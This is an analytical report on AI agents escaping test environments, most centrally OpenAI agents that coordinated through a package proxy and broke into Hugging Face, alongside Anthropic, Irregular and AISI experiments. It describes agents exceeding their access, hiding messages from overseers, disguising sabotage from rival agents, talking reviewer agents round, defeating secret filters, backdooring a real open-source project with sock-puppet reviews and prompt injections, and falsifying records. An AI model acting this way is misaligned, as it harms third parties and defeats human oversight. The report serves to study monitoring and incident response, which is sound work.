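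The commercial models' refusals delayed the investigation, and a defender who doesn't know which credentials are stolen can't be sure of having shut the attacker out. But Hugging Face's monitoring had already flagged the attack, so Help Net Security goes further than the evidence when it suggests that effective defence would have been impossible without leaving commercial models. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on those models. It advised defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run on their own hardware.

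The incident also doesn't settle whether open models help attackers. When Hugging Face wrote its first disclosure, it couldn't tell whether the attacker was using an open model or a jailbroken commercial one. The attacker was actually using OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI itself had removed their safeguards.

### Old weaknesses and old defences

An opinion piece in SC Media uses the attack to argue that defence at human speed has failed. This fairly describes the response over that weekend but not established defences in general, and the piece acknowledges that the important bugs were in ordinary isolation and data-processing code.

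Security specialists recognised nearly everything the agents did. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques "mundane" and says only the autonomy was new. It was written before the technical reports came out, but the later details mostly support it. The agents did find new flaws, including the one in the package proxy. Inside Hugging Face, however, they got furthest with a shared administrator credential, a reusable network key and a signing key stored where a compromised program could read it, all of which a skilled person could have used.

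Elastic matched its existing detection rules to each stage of the attack. Some trigger when a data-processing program unexpectedly opens a command shell, others when a program collects credentials or reads many Kubernetes secrets in quick succession. Elastic sells these rules, and it tested part of its product on a reconstruction of the attack that used public reports and invented data. The exercise shows that rules exist for this kind of behaviour, but not that they would have triggered at Hugging Face or that anyone would have noticed the resulting alerts among the others. Elastic says it doesn't claim to cover agents designed to evade its rules.

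Several permission rules stood in the agents' way, with different results:

| Permission rule | What the agents tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets may load data only from listed web addresses | Fetching cloud credentials over the network | Blocked, but the agents read local files instead |
| A worker's temporary credentials give limited rights on the cluster | Listing other programs and reading secrets | Denied, but other agents had stronger credentials |
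| Only listed network addresses may connect to the main database | Connecting to it twice | Both attempts failed |
| Limits on what automatic code builds may run | Proposing a code change to expose more credentials | No change reached customers |

Accounts of the last case differ. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the controls blocked the attempt, while OpenAI says the proposed change triggered an automatic process that sent a signal to an outside address. Both could be true if the process ran but exposed no credentials.

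The first two rules worked as intended but left another route open. The database rule did better because it applied to every connection, whatever password the agents had stolen. Two attempts are a weak test, though, and the agents may have stopped trying because the answers they wanted were elsewhere.

Most of Hugging Face's repairs did not require a better way to recognise AI agents. It closed both flaws, stopped workers from reaching cloud credentials and replaced shared access with narrower permissions.

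Lee also recommends the much older trick of planting fake credentials and systems. No legitimate user has a reason to touch them, so almost every alert they trigger is real. These agents would probably have been easy to catch this way, since they repeatedly tested the credentials they found. An attacker that expects decoys could test fewer credentials, but it would then pass up some real ones.

### An earlier attack with people in charge

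In November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude agents in a large attack to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Human operators chose the targets, broke the work into small requests that each looked harmless, and told Claude it was doing security tests for a legitimate firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

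Splitting up the work got around Claude's refusals, much as two models in the experiment by Jones and colleagues divided a task that neither would do alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little need for this because OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse, and they also chose their own target.

Sceptics doubted how autonomous the GTG-1002 attack was. They objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that outsiders could use to check its account, and that the attackers had relied on widely available hacking tools. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work. The SANS Internet Storm Center was similarly suspicious of OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face intrusion, warning that such disclosures can also advertise a powerful model. That suspicion is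 harder to sustain now that Hugging Face has published its own reconstruction and outside researchers have examined the agents' behaviour.

The Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first publicly documented attack to run without a person directing it. But earlier in July, the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, by an agent it named Jadepuffer (Fortune, 2026). Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays, so even if an agent carried out every step, somebody presumably launched it for money.

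The lack of a human attacker at Hugging Face also complicates the legal position. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988 that he calls another experiment that escaped the lab. A reader replied that prosecutors were able to prove that the worm's author, Robert Morris, acted intentionally, while OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

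## The warnings at OpenAI before the intrusion

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. In late May, staff saw agents passing notes and using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June, and an outage exposed them on 5 July. The agents carried on after the first two warnings. After the third, OpenAI repaired the system the agents had taken over and restarted its tests two days later.

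The system was Artifactory, the package proxy through which the agents later escaped. JFrog makes Artifactory, and OpenAI ran its own copy. The events and dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What caught it | Who knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Passed notes and reached the internet | Staff noticed | One internal team | None reported |
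| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Monitoring tool | On-call responders | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory | Outage, then an alert | Responders and their leaders | Shut down and rebuild, resume tests on 7 July |
| 8–18 July | Rebuilt the message board, broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported at OpenAI | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account | None |
| 19–20 July | Took over an internal cluster | Monitoring tool | Responders, then company leaders | Stop the test |

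### Notes in a shared service

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task. The task depended on files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but in the process it saved a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file it needed, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own.

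OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for installing software, which also let them leave files for each other. They weren't exploiting a flaw at this stage. The login allowed more than its designers intended, like the ping tool that would also pass on other commands.

On 26 May agents got Artifactory to fetch pages from the internet for them. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI hasn't named the team or reported any decision the team made. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. But it seems that few people at the company were told. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message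 board.

The delay probably did more harm than anyone could have foreseen in May. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June. That model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier agents had left, and it later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. If OpenAI had removed the message board in late May, it would have been gone about two weeks before this training started.

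A warning sign also appeared outside the company on 13 May, when OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the site's servers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found the traces in September. He and others who reviewed the traces thought the agents were testing the network for a way in, but saw no evidence that they found one. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but its report mentions only an agent using an exposed login to look for a file.

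### An alert that people investigated and understood

On the evening of 26 June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make themselves administrators. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program contacts many points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, the test of hacking skill that later led to the intrusion. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

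This is the clearest case in which a detection rule worked but the judgement that followed failed. The tool caught real misbehaviour within about a day of the takeover, and the investigators understood much of what they found.

OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that hacking tests produce suspicious traffic by design. An agent told to break into a program will look for ways in, so stopping every test that looked like an attack would mean stopping all of them. The same port sweep in a department that doesn't run hacking tests, such as payroll, would probably have got a different response.

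ExploitGym gives each agent a particular piece of software to attack, and Artifactory wasn't it, so the responders didn't have to decide whether the agents meant harm. Under a rule agreed in advance to stop a run as soon as an agent touched a machine outside its assignment, nobody on call would have had to weigh the value of the test against a vague risk.

Stopping the run would not have fully solved the problem, because the agents had already created two administrator accounts and other runs used the same copy of Artifactory. But the first confirmed use of the add-ons that gave the agents lasting control was on 29 June. A thorough investigation on 27 June might have found the takeover before then, eight days earlier than OpenAI did.

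### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working. Responders investigated an alert on 5 July and found an unauthorised account and add-ons that could run commands. By then, the agents had had administrator access for more than a week. The overload led to their discovery, and agents that sent less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

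The responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also removed the shared login from new work, blocked the known route to administrator access and restricted what agents could request. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. That day, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

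These were sensible fixes for a software flaw, but they did not address the agents' behaviour. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages, but not what the new model had learned from training alongside them. On 8 July its agents found that they could create folders without logging in, and they put their messages in the folder names. They also regained internet access. Like the patches to KataGo, the repair blocked the known method but left the underlying weakness, which here was a shared service that agents could write to and that could reach the internet.

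The leaders who handled the incident might have delayed the restart if they had known more. Someone at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it on 27 June. But OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to those leaders on 5 July. OpenAI seems to have treated each warning as a new problem, although together the warnings showed that agents kept finding ways to communicate and escape.

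### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the restart on 7 July and midday on 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. The claim that detection worked and people failed therefore fits June much better than July.

OpenAI had a suitable way to detect signs of misbehaviour. It used AI models to monitor another model's chain of thought, the text in which that model works through a problem before acting. These monitors covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI had not switched them on for the tests in this incident.

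On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. A permission rule in OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then went through Artifactory. An agent in a sealed test has little reason to contact an outside address, so the blocked attempt could have triggered an alert, but OpenAI doesn't mention one.

The agents then attacked OpenAI itself. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Less than three hours later, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They then took over the machine hosting Artifactory. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That isn't slow for a human team on a Sunday, but the agents did much of their damage in that time.

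Even then, nobody at OpenAI connected the alert to the attack Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies worked out the connection on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials. That day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

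### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out an outside investigation with Redwood Research. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the rebuilt message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

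The agent that started the main version of the board had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They divided up the work, passed files to each other, and developed signals for telling others to wait or stop. One agent that arrived on 9 July handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

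Agents with impossible tasks caused much of this. According to OpenAI, the 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The May notes had also come from agents that couldn't finish their work. A sudden rise in agents stuck on broken tasks might therefore have been a useful warning in itself.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained their test answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Early accounts described the attack as a search for the answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate them within hours of finding each other.

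Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while others went along after encouragement. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. It had no more reason to trust the message than did the code-running agents in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiments.

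The attack slowed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but couldn't establish the cause. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the investigators could check

METR had unusually good access. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though many had small gaps. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of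 free use of OpenAI's models.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR couldn't rule out that they had sometimes misled it deliberately. METR also found that agents had falsified some of the records. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good estimates rather than exact counts.

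A more serious limit on what the investigation can show about the warnings is the period OpenAI chose for it, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all of the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation also excluded OpenAI's own response and the quality of its safeguards. METR can therefore confirm much of what the agents did in July, but not who at OpenAI knew about them in May and June. That information comes from OpenAI's own statements and from reporting based on unnamed sources.

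Reuters' *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, published in July, cites three people who said an agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems explaining how agents could escape the company's restrictions. One of them also said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't link either event to the attack. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but didn't say what they were. OpenAI's own report later confirmed that agents had left notes for each other, which makes the claim about the notes more credible.

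### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

The alerts that mattered are easy to pick out after an attack. At the time, a security team sees them mixed in with everything else, and even a very good detector can produce enough false alarms to hide them.

Take again a company with a million actions a day to watch and a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If ten actions are hostile and the detector catches 99% of those, it raises about 1,010 alerts, of which ten are real. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes some 50 hours. Catching the last 1% of hostile actions would barely change these numbers. What helps is reducing the false positive rate:

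| False positive rate | Alerts per day | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 110 | 9% | 5.5 hours |
| 0.001% | 20 | 50% | 1 hour |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 99% of hostile actions at lower false-alarm rates. Real detectors usually miss more attacks when they are set to raise fewer false alarms, as the prompt-injection detectors did when researchers tightened their thresholds.

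Alert fatigue makes attacks even harder to catch. Suppose the company has one analyst, who can review 160 of the 1,010 alerts in an eight-hour day and picks them at random. If all ten hostile actions belong to the same attack, the analyst needs to notice only one, and there is about an 82% chance that the 160 include at least one. But after weeks in which 99 alerts in 100 were false alarms, the analyst might dismiss nine out of ten real alerts while still reviewing 160 alerts a day. The chance of noticing the attack that day would then fall to about 15%, and hiring a second, equally tired analyst would raise it only to about 27%.

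This arithmetic would help explain an unopened alert, but not the events of 27 June, when responders opened the alert and found its cause. Habit may still have played a part, because when nearly every alert during a hacking test is caused by the test itself, people tend to assume the same about the next one. The remedy for that is a clear rule about when to stop a test, since a better detector would have sent the same alert to the same people.

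### OpenAI's defence of its safeguards

OpenAI's main reply is that the agents ran without the protections its customers get. After the incident, it tested several of these protections on ExploitGym or on records of the attack.

OpenAI found that its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' answers in the test. Using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested it on. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

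These claims are plausible. METR also thought that the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it didn't test this. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, calls some of them preliminary, and already knew what the attack looked like. It reviewed past records with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success is partly due to OpenAI's knowledge of the attack they were tested on. Nobody has reported testing whether agents that knew about these protections could get around them. Most of the defences studied by Nasr and colleagues failed that kind of test.

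Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. By a crude calculation, it would have left seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to METR, a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and then devised the first attack on the dataset service. That agent might have got no further with fewer others to help it, but the damage attackers can do doesn't depend only on their number.

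Whether paging people earlier would have helped also depends on what they would have done. The responders on 27 June received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

The comparison to OpenAI's products is also imperfect because filters that block hacking would defeat the purpose of a hacking test, so OpenAI had a reason to remove them. It had much less reason to leave off monitors that only observe, since they wouldn't have changed the models' scores unless someone intervened. A test with the other safeguards off also needs closer monitoring than an ordinary product does.

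### The critics

OpenAI acknowledges that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some of the signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and points out that the company hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

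Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that catching the May probing could have prevented the much larger attack in July. That may be right, but it assumes OpenAI would have acted on the discovery. An internal team noticed the unauthorised internet access two weeks after the probing, and the July attack still happened.

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result. The reporters saw messages describing the employees' concerns, so this part of the account doesn't rely on memory alone.

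If the account is accurate, the failure on 27 June looks less like one poor decision by whoever was on call, because people who think their employer wants tests finished quickly will hesitate to stop one on a weekend. This is an inference, as nothing published shows that the on-call staff knew about the emails or felt any pressure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes much further in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). He calls for OpenAI to replace its management and says that the board should be liable if it does nothing.

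### Who has to justify carrying on

OpenAI has changed both what it monitors and how it responds to alerts. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the controls weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack alone, because it was also preparing for a more capable model, Astra.

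The change most relevant to the events of 27 June concerns the most severe alerts, which now page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. The port sweep was real, so if it had counted as severe, the responders would have had to pause the test under the new rule.

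OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run, which should make one team's discovery more likely to reach the others. It is also building tools that end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. These would remove some of the delay that let the agents read hundreds of secrets on 19 July, but a false alarm could then stop an expensive experiment.

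The 30-minute rule can cover only a small share of alerts, because the thousand false alarms a day in the example above would mean one every 86 seconds, and the tests would hardly run. So the outcome depends on which alerts OpenAI rates as severe. It says that breaking through a critical security boundary counts as severe, but it hasn't published the full criteria. A port sweep during a hacking test could get a low rating, much as Hugging Face's software detected a wider attack the same month but didn't mark it as critical.

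## Agents that attacked rivals and filters without being told to

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and many of them had tasks they couldn't finish. Three other organisations published tests in 2026 in which agents under similar pressure attacked something nobody had told them to attack. Two of these tests involved ordinary work, such as rewriting a program or looking up a document.

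### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had instructions to translate the same Python backend (the part of a web service that runs on the server) into a different programming language. Each had its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. The copies started with no information about one another. Each run lasted four hours.

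The three agents had enough authority on the shared machine to lock each other out. Their only incentive was to finish the task, but each agent's progress undid the work of the other two.

Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled their rivals' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and deployed malware that copied itself. Some disguised their attacks to evade each other's detection rules, though they had been neither trained nor instructed to do so. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog script would leave it alone. Another, on Opus 4.8, gave its kill script a random name and labelled it a health monitor, so that a search for the script's name wouldn't find it.

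Anthropic reports how the conflicts ended in 120 runs per model, but not the share of runs that included sabotage. With Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic offers for cybersecurity work, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. The truce rate doesn't show how often Mythos 5 attacked, because in some of its runs one agent shut the others out by force before giving them their access back.

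In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic doesn't count how often this happened, or how often an agent asked for help before it attacked anyone. A person could have ended the conflict quickly by saying which language the company wanted.

Some truces also left the users out. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the job their users had assigned. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. A contest is much better than malware, but two of the three users would still have found that their agent had agreed to abandon their instructions.

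Agents can also cause the same damage as an attack without seeing anyone as a rival. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that had no way to coordinate shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. The system's owner would have had trouble telling this from a deliberate attempt to overload it.

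### Routine work at an invented company

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, built a network for a fictional firm called MegaCorp and ran agents based on publicly available models in it. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) describes three jobs that went wrong. Irregular didn't mention hacking or security in the agents' instructions, but it did urge them to succeed.

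| Job | Pressure in the instructions | What the agents could use | What blocked them | What some agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up when the chief executive will step down | Refuse to take no for an answer | An ordinary wiki login, a command line, the internet | Only administrators could open the document | Forged administrator access with a key exposed in the wiki's source code |
| Save a file to the backup server | Treat downloads as urgent and accept no errors | Low-privilege commands in a sandbox | Antivirus software | Switched off the antivirus with an administrator password found in a file |
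| Write a social media post from a technical document | Never stop before the post is out | The document, which contained a password, and a publishing tool | A filter for leaked secrets | Hid the password in the text of the post |

In the wiki case, one agent managed the work and another did the research to answer an employee's question. At first, the researcher rightly reported that it lacked permission. The manager, which had been told to find creative ways around obstacles, invented an emergency, claimed that the board was furious and ordered the researcher to exploit vulnerabilities. The agents obtained the answer but gained nothing else.

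In the other two cases, a malicious user asked the agents to save malware or post a password, so these are partly attacks directed by a person. But the user didn't tell the agents to defeat the safeguards, or how. In the social media case, the agent that reviewed posts first refused to publish a password. The writing agent replied that management had approved it and that the decision was above their pay grade, and in some runs the reviewer gave in. When the filter blocked the post, the two agents sometimes attacked its detection rule adaptively, trying one disguise after another until one passed.

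These outcomes weren't typical. Most runs of the social media case ended in a refusal, and the backup agent usually stopped once the antivirus had blocked the file. Irregular gives no rates, so its report is evidence that agents can behave this way, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Two of the three MegaCorp cases involved security mistakes that would have helped a human intruder just as much, like the over-powerful credentials at Hugging Face. An administrator password sat in a file the backup agent could read, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice, and the wiki depended on a secret key that anyone could find. For these two cases, Irregular goes too far in arguing that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards and that its controls failed because their designers had a different threat in mind. The filter supports that argument better, because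 it failed without an exposed password or key.

### Fake reviewers for a real software project

The agents in the third test reached real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through a hacking exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data, the "flag", in a simulated company network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise, across 10 runs.

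The agents' only prize was the flag. They had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The instructions didn't forbid them to involve outsiders or deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had what they needed for the intended solution, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

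Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found two software developers through chance matches, such as a project name that resembled a keyword in the test. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent planned to insert malicious code into a project that one of them maintained, then wait for the simulated network to install the update, but the network would never have installed it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

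The agent hid the code inside a working bug fix and submitted it for approval. It then posted from a second account, posing as a user who had checked the code and found it harmless. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and submitted another version, one of three in all. It also sent files to the maintainers under false names and planted hidden instructions (a prompt injection) for AI coding assistants that might read the discussion.

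People stopped the attack. The bystander read the code, the maintainer refused to accept it, and a member of the public, suspicious of the files, opened them in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it.

AISI's monitoring detected the agent on 28 July because it was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour. OpenAI had responded much less firmly to the port sweep a month earlier. But AISI's tool was a general monitor for the research network, and it alerted staff only after the agent had contacted strangers. An agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run such agents with no limits on their network access.

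Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Counting affected runs is fairer than counting actions, since one persistent agent can take many actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35, or 3%. Even these rates are a weak basis for comparing the models, because AISI hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions. The runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others taking the same test, and later agents found and used them.

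### Telling the agent that the target is real

The agent may have attacked because it mistook the developers for characters in the exercise. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", but kept treating the two developers as part of the scenario.

If the attack was an honest mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI in simulated copies of the exercise. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the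 researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm real people, but it often attacked in those same situations.

The model's errors also favoured the attack. It gave bad reasons for believing that a target was simulated, but never for believing that one was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The targets in these copies were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true, but Järviniemi and colleagues judged its arguments invalid. They saw the same pattern in the original incident.

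This matters for defences that read an agent's reasoning, because a monitor that looks for an intention to harm someone may find only a sincere-sounding statement that nobody real is involved. It also suggests that telling the agent in the prompt to respect outsiders would have been weak protection, though AISI was still unwise to leave that instruction out.

Other models have the problem to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 varied scenarios to test whether models would attack software suppliers unrelated to their task, and models from several developers sometimes did. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted the original run from a fixed point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to an agent already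 in that position. From a fresh start, only 21% of Mythos 5's runs included any unsanctioned action.

Models newer than Mythos 5 did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case the good results might not carry over to real work.

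### How much the set-ups explain

An obvious objection is that the researchers set up their experiments to produce this behavior. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* describes Anthropic's agents as deliberately set up to conflict. Irregular's manager agent had orders to be ruthless. AISI told its agents to hack something, removed the filters and sometimes made the task look impossible.

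The objection is right about frequency, because none of these tests measures how often an agent in an ordinary office would attack a colleague's work. Irregular doesn't report a comparison with calmer instructions, so its claim that urgent wording contributes to attacks is plausible but untested. Serious cases do seem rare among the transcripts developers have searched. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million of the company's transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found nothing as severe as four incidents it already knew about, all from hacking tests.

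But the conditions in the tests can easily arise in ordinary use. Two managers can give agents incompatible instructions without knowing it, and Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Developers often tell agents that a task is urgent or that they should work around errors, because agents then finish more jobs. Irregular also cites two cases from outside its laboratory. In one, which a user described on Reddit in February 2026, a coding agent was trying to stop a web server when it met a password prompt, and it found another way to get full control of the machine. In the other, a model used login tokens it came across, including one it had identified as somebody else's.

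The set-up also can't explain why models behaved so differently within the same test. Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce in conditions where Opus 4.6 agents mostly fought on or locked each other out. In AISI's exercise, however, Mythos 5 was the more aggressive model. Behaviour therefore depends on both the pressure and the model, and a model that copes well with one kind of pressure may cope badly with another.

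An employee who hears "don't take no for an answer" normally understands that this doesn't permit forging a login. A company can't count on its AI agents to show the same restraint, even if they usually do. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, are refused permission on 2% of them, and attack the obstacle in one in 1,000 of those cases. They would then carry out an attack every five days on average.

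### An attacker with a login and a job to do

A threat model is a security team's account of who might attack, how they would get in and what they want. Many defences assume an outsider who has to break in. An agent like those at MegaCorp is already inside, with a valid login and a task from an employee. Irregular distinguishes such an agent from one that an outsider has hijacked, because there may be no outsider involved.

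Identity checks do little against such an agent. The agents didn't breach the divisions in MegaCorp's network or trigger its web attack filter, because they used permitted connections and sent requests that looked valid. In Anthropic's experiment, all three agents were doing authorised work, so there was no intruder to remove. The combination of their instructions caused the fault.

Many of the precautions companies take against human insiders depend on human motives. Employers check for debts and grudges, and the risk of dismissal or prison deters most people. An agent that forges a login to answer a question has no grudge, gains nothing for itself and doesn't fear losing its job. Separating duties is also less effective between two agents than between two people. The reviewer at MegaCorp could veto a post, but it had instructions not to criticise much, and the other agent persuaded it to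 agree. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake independently. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a shared project.

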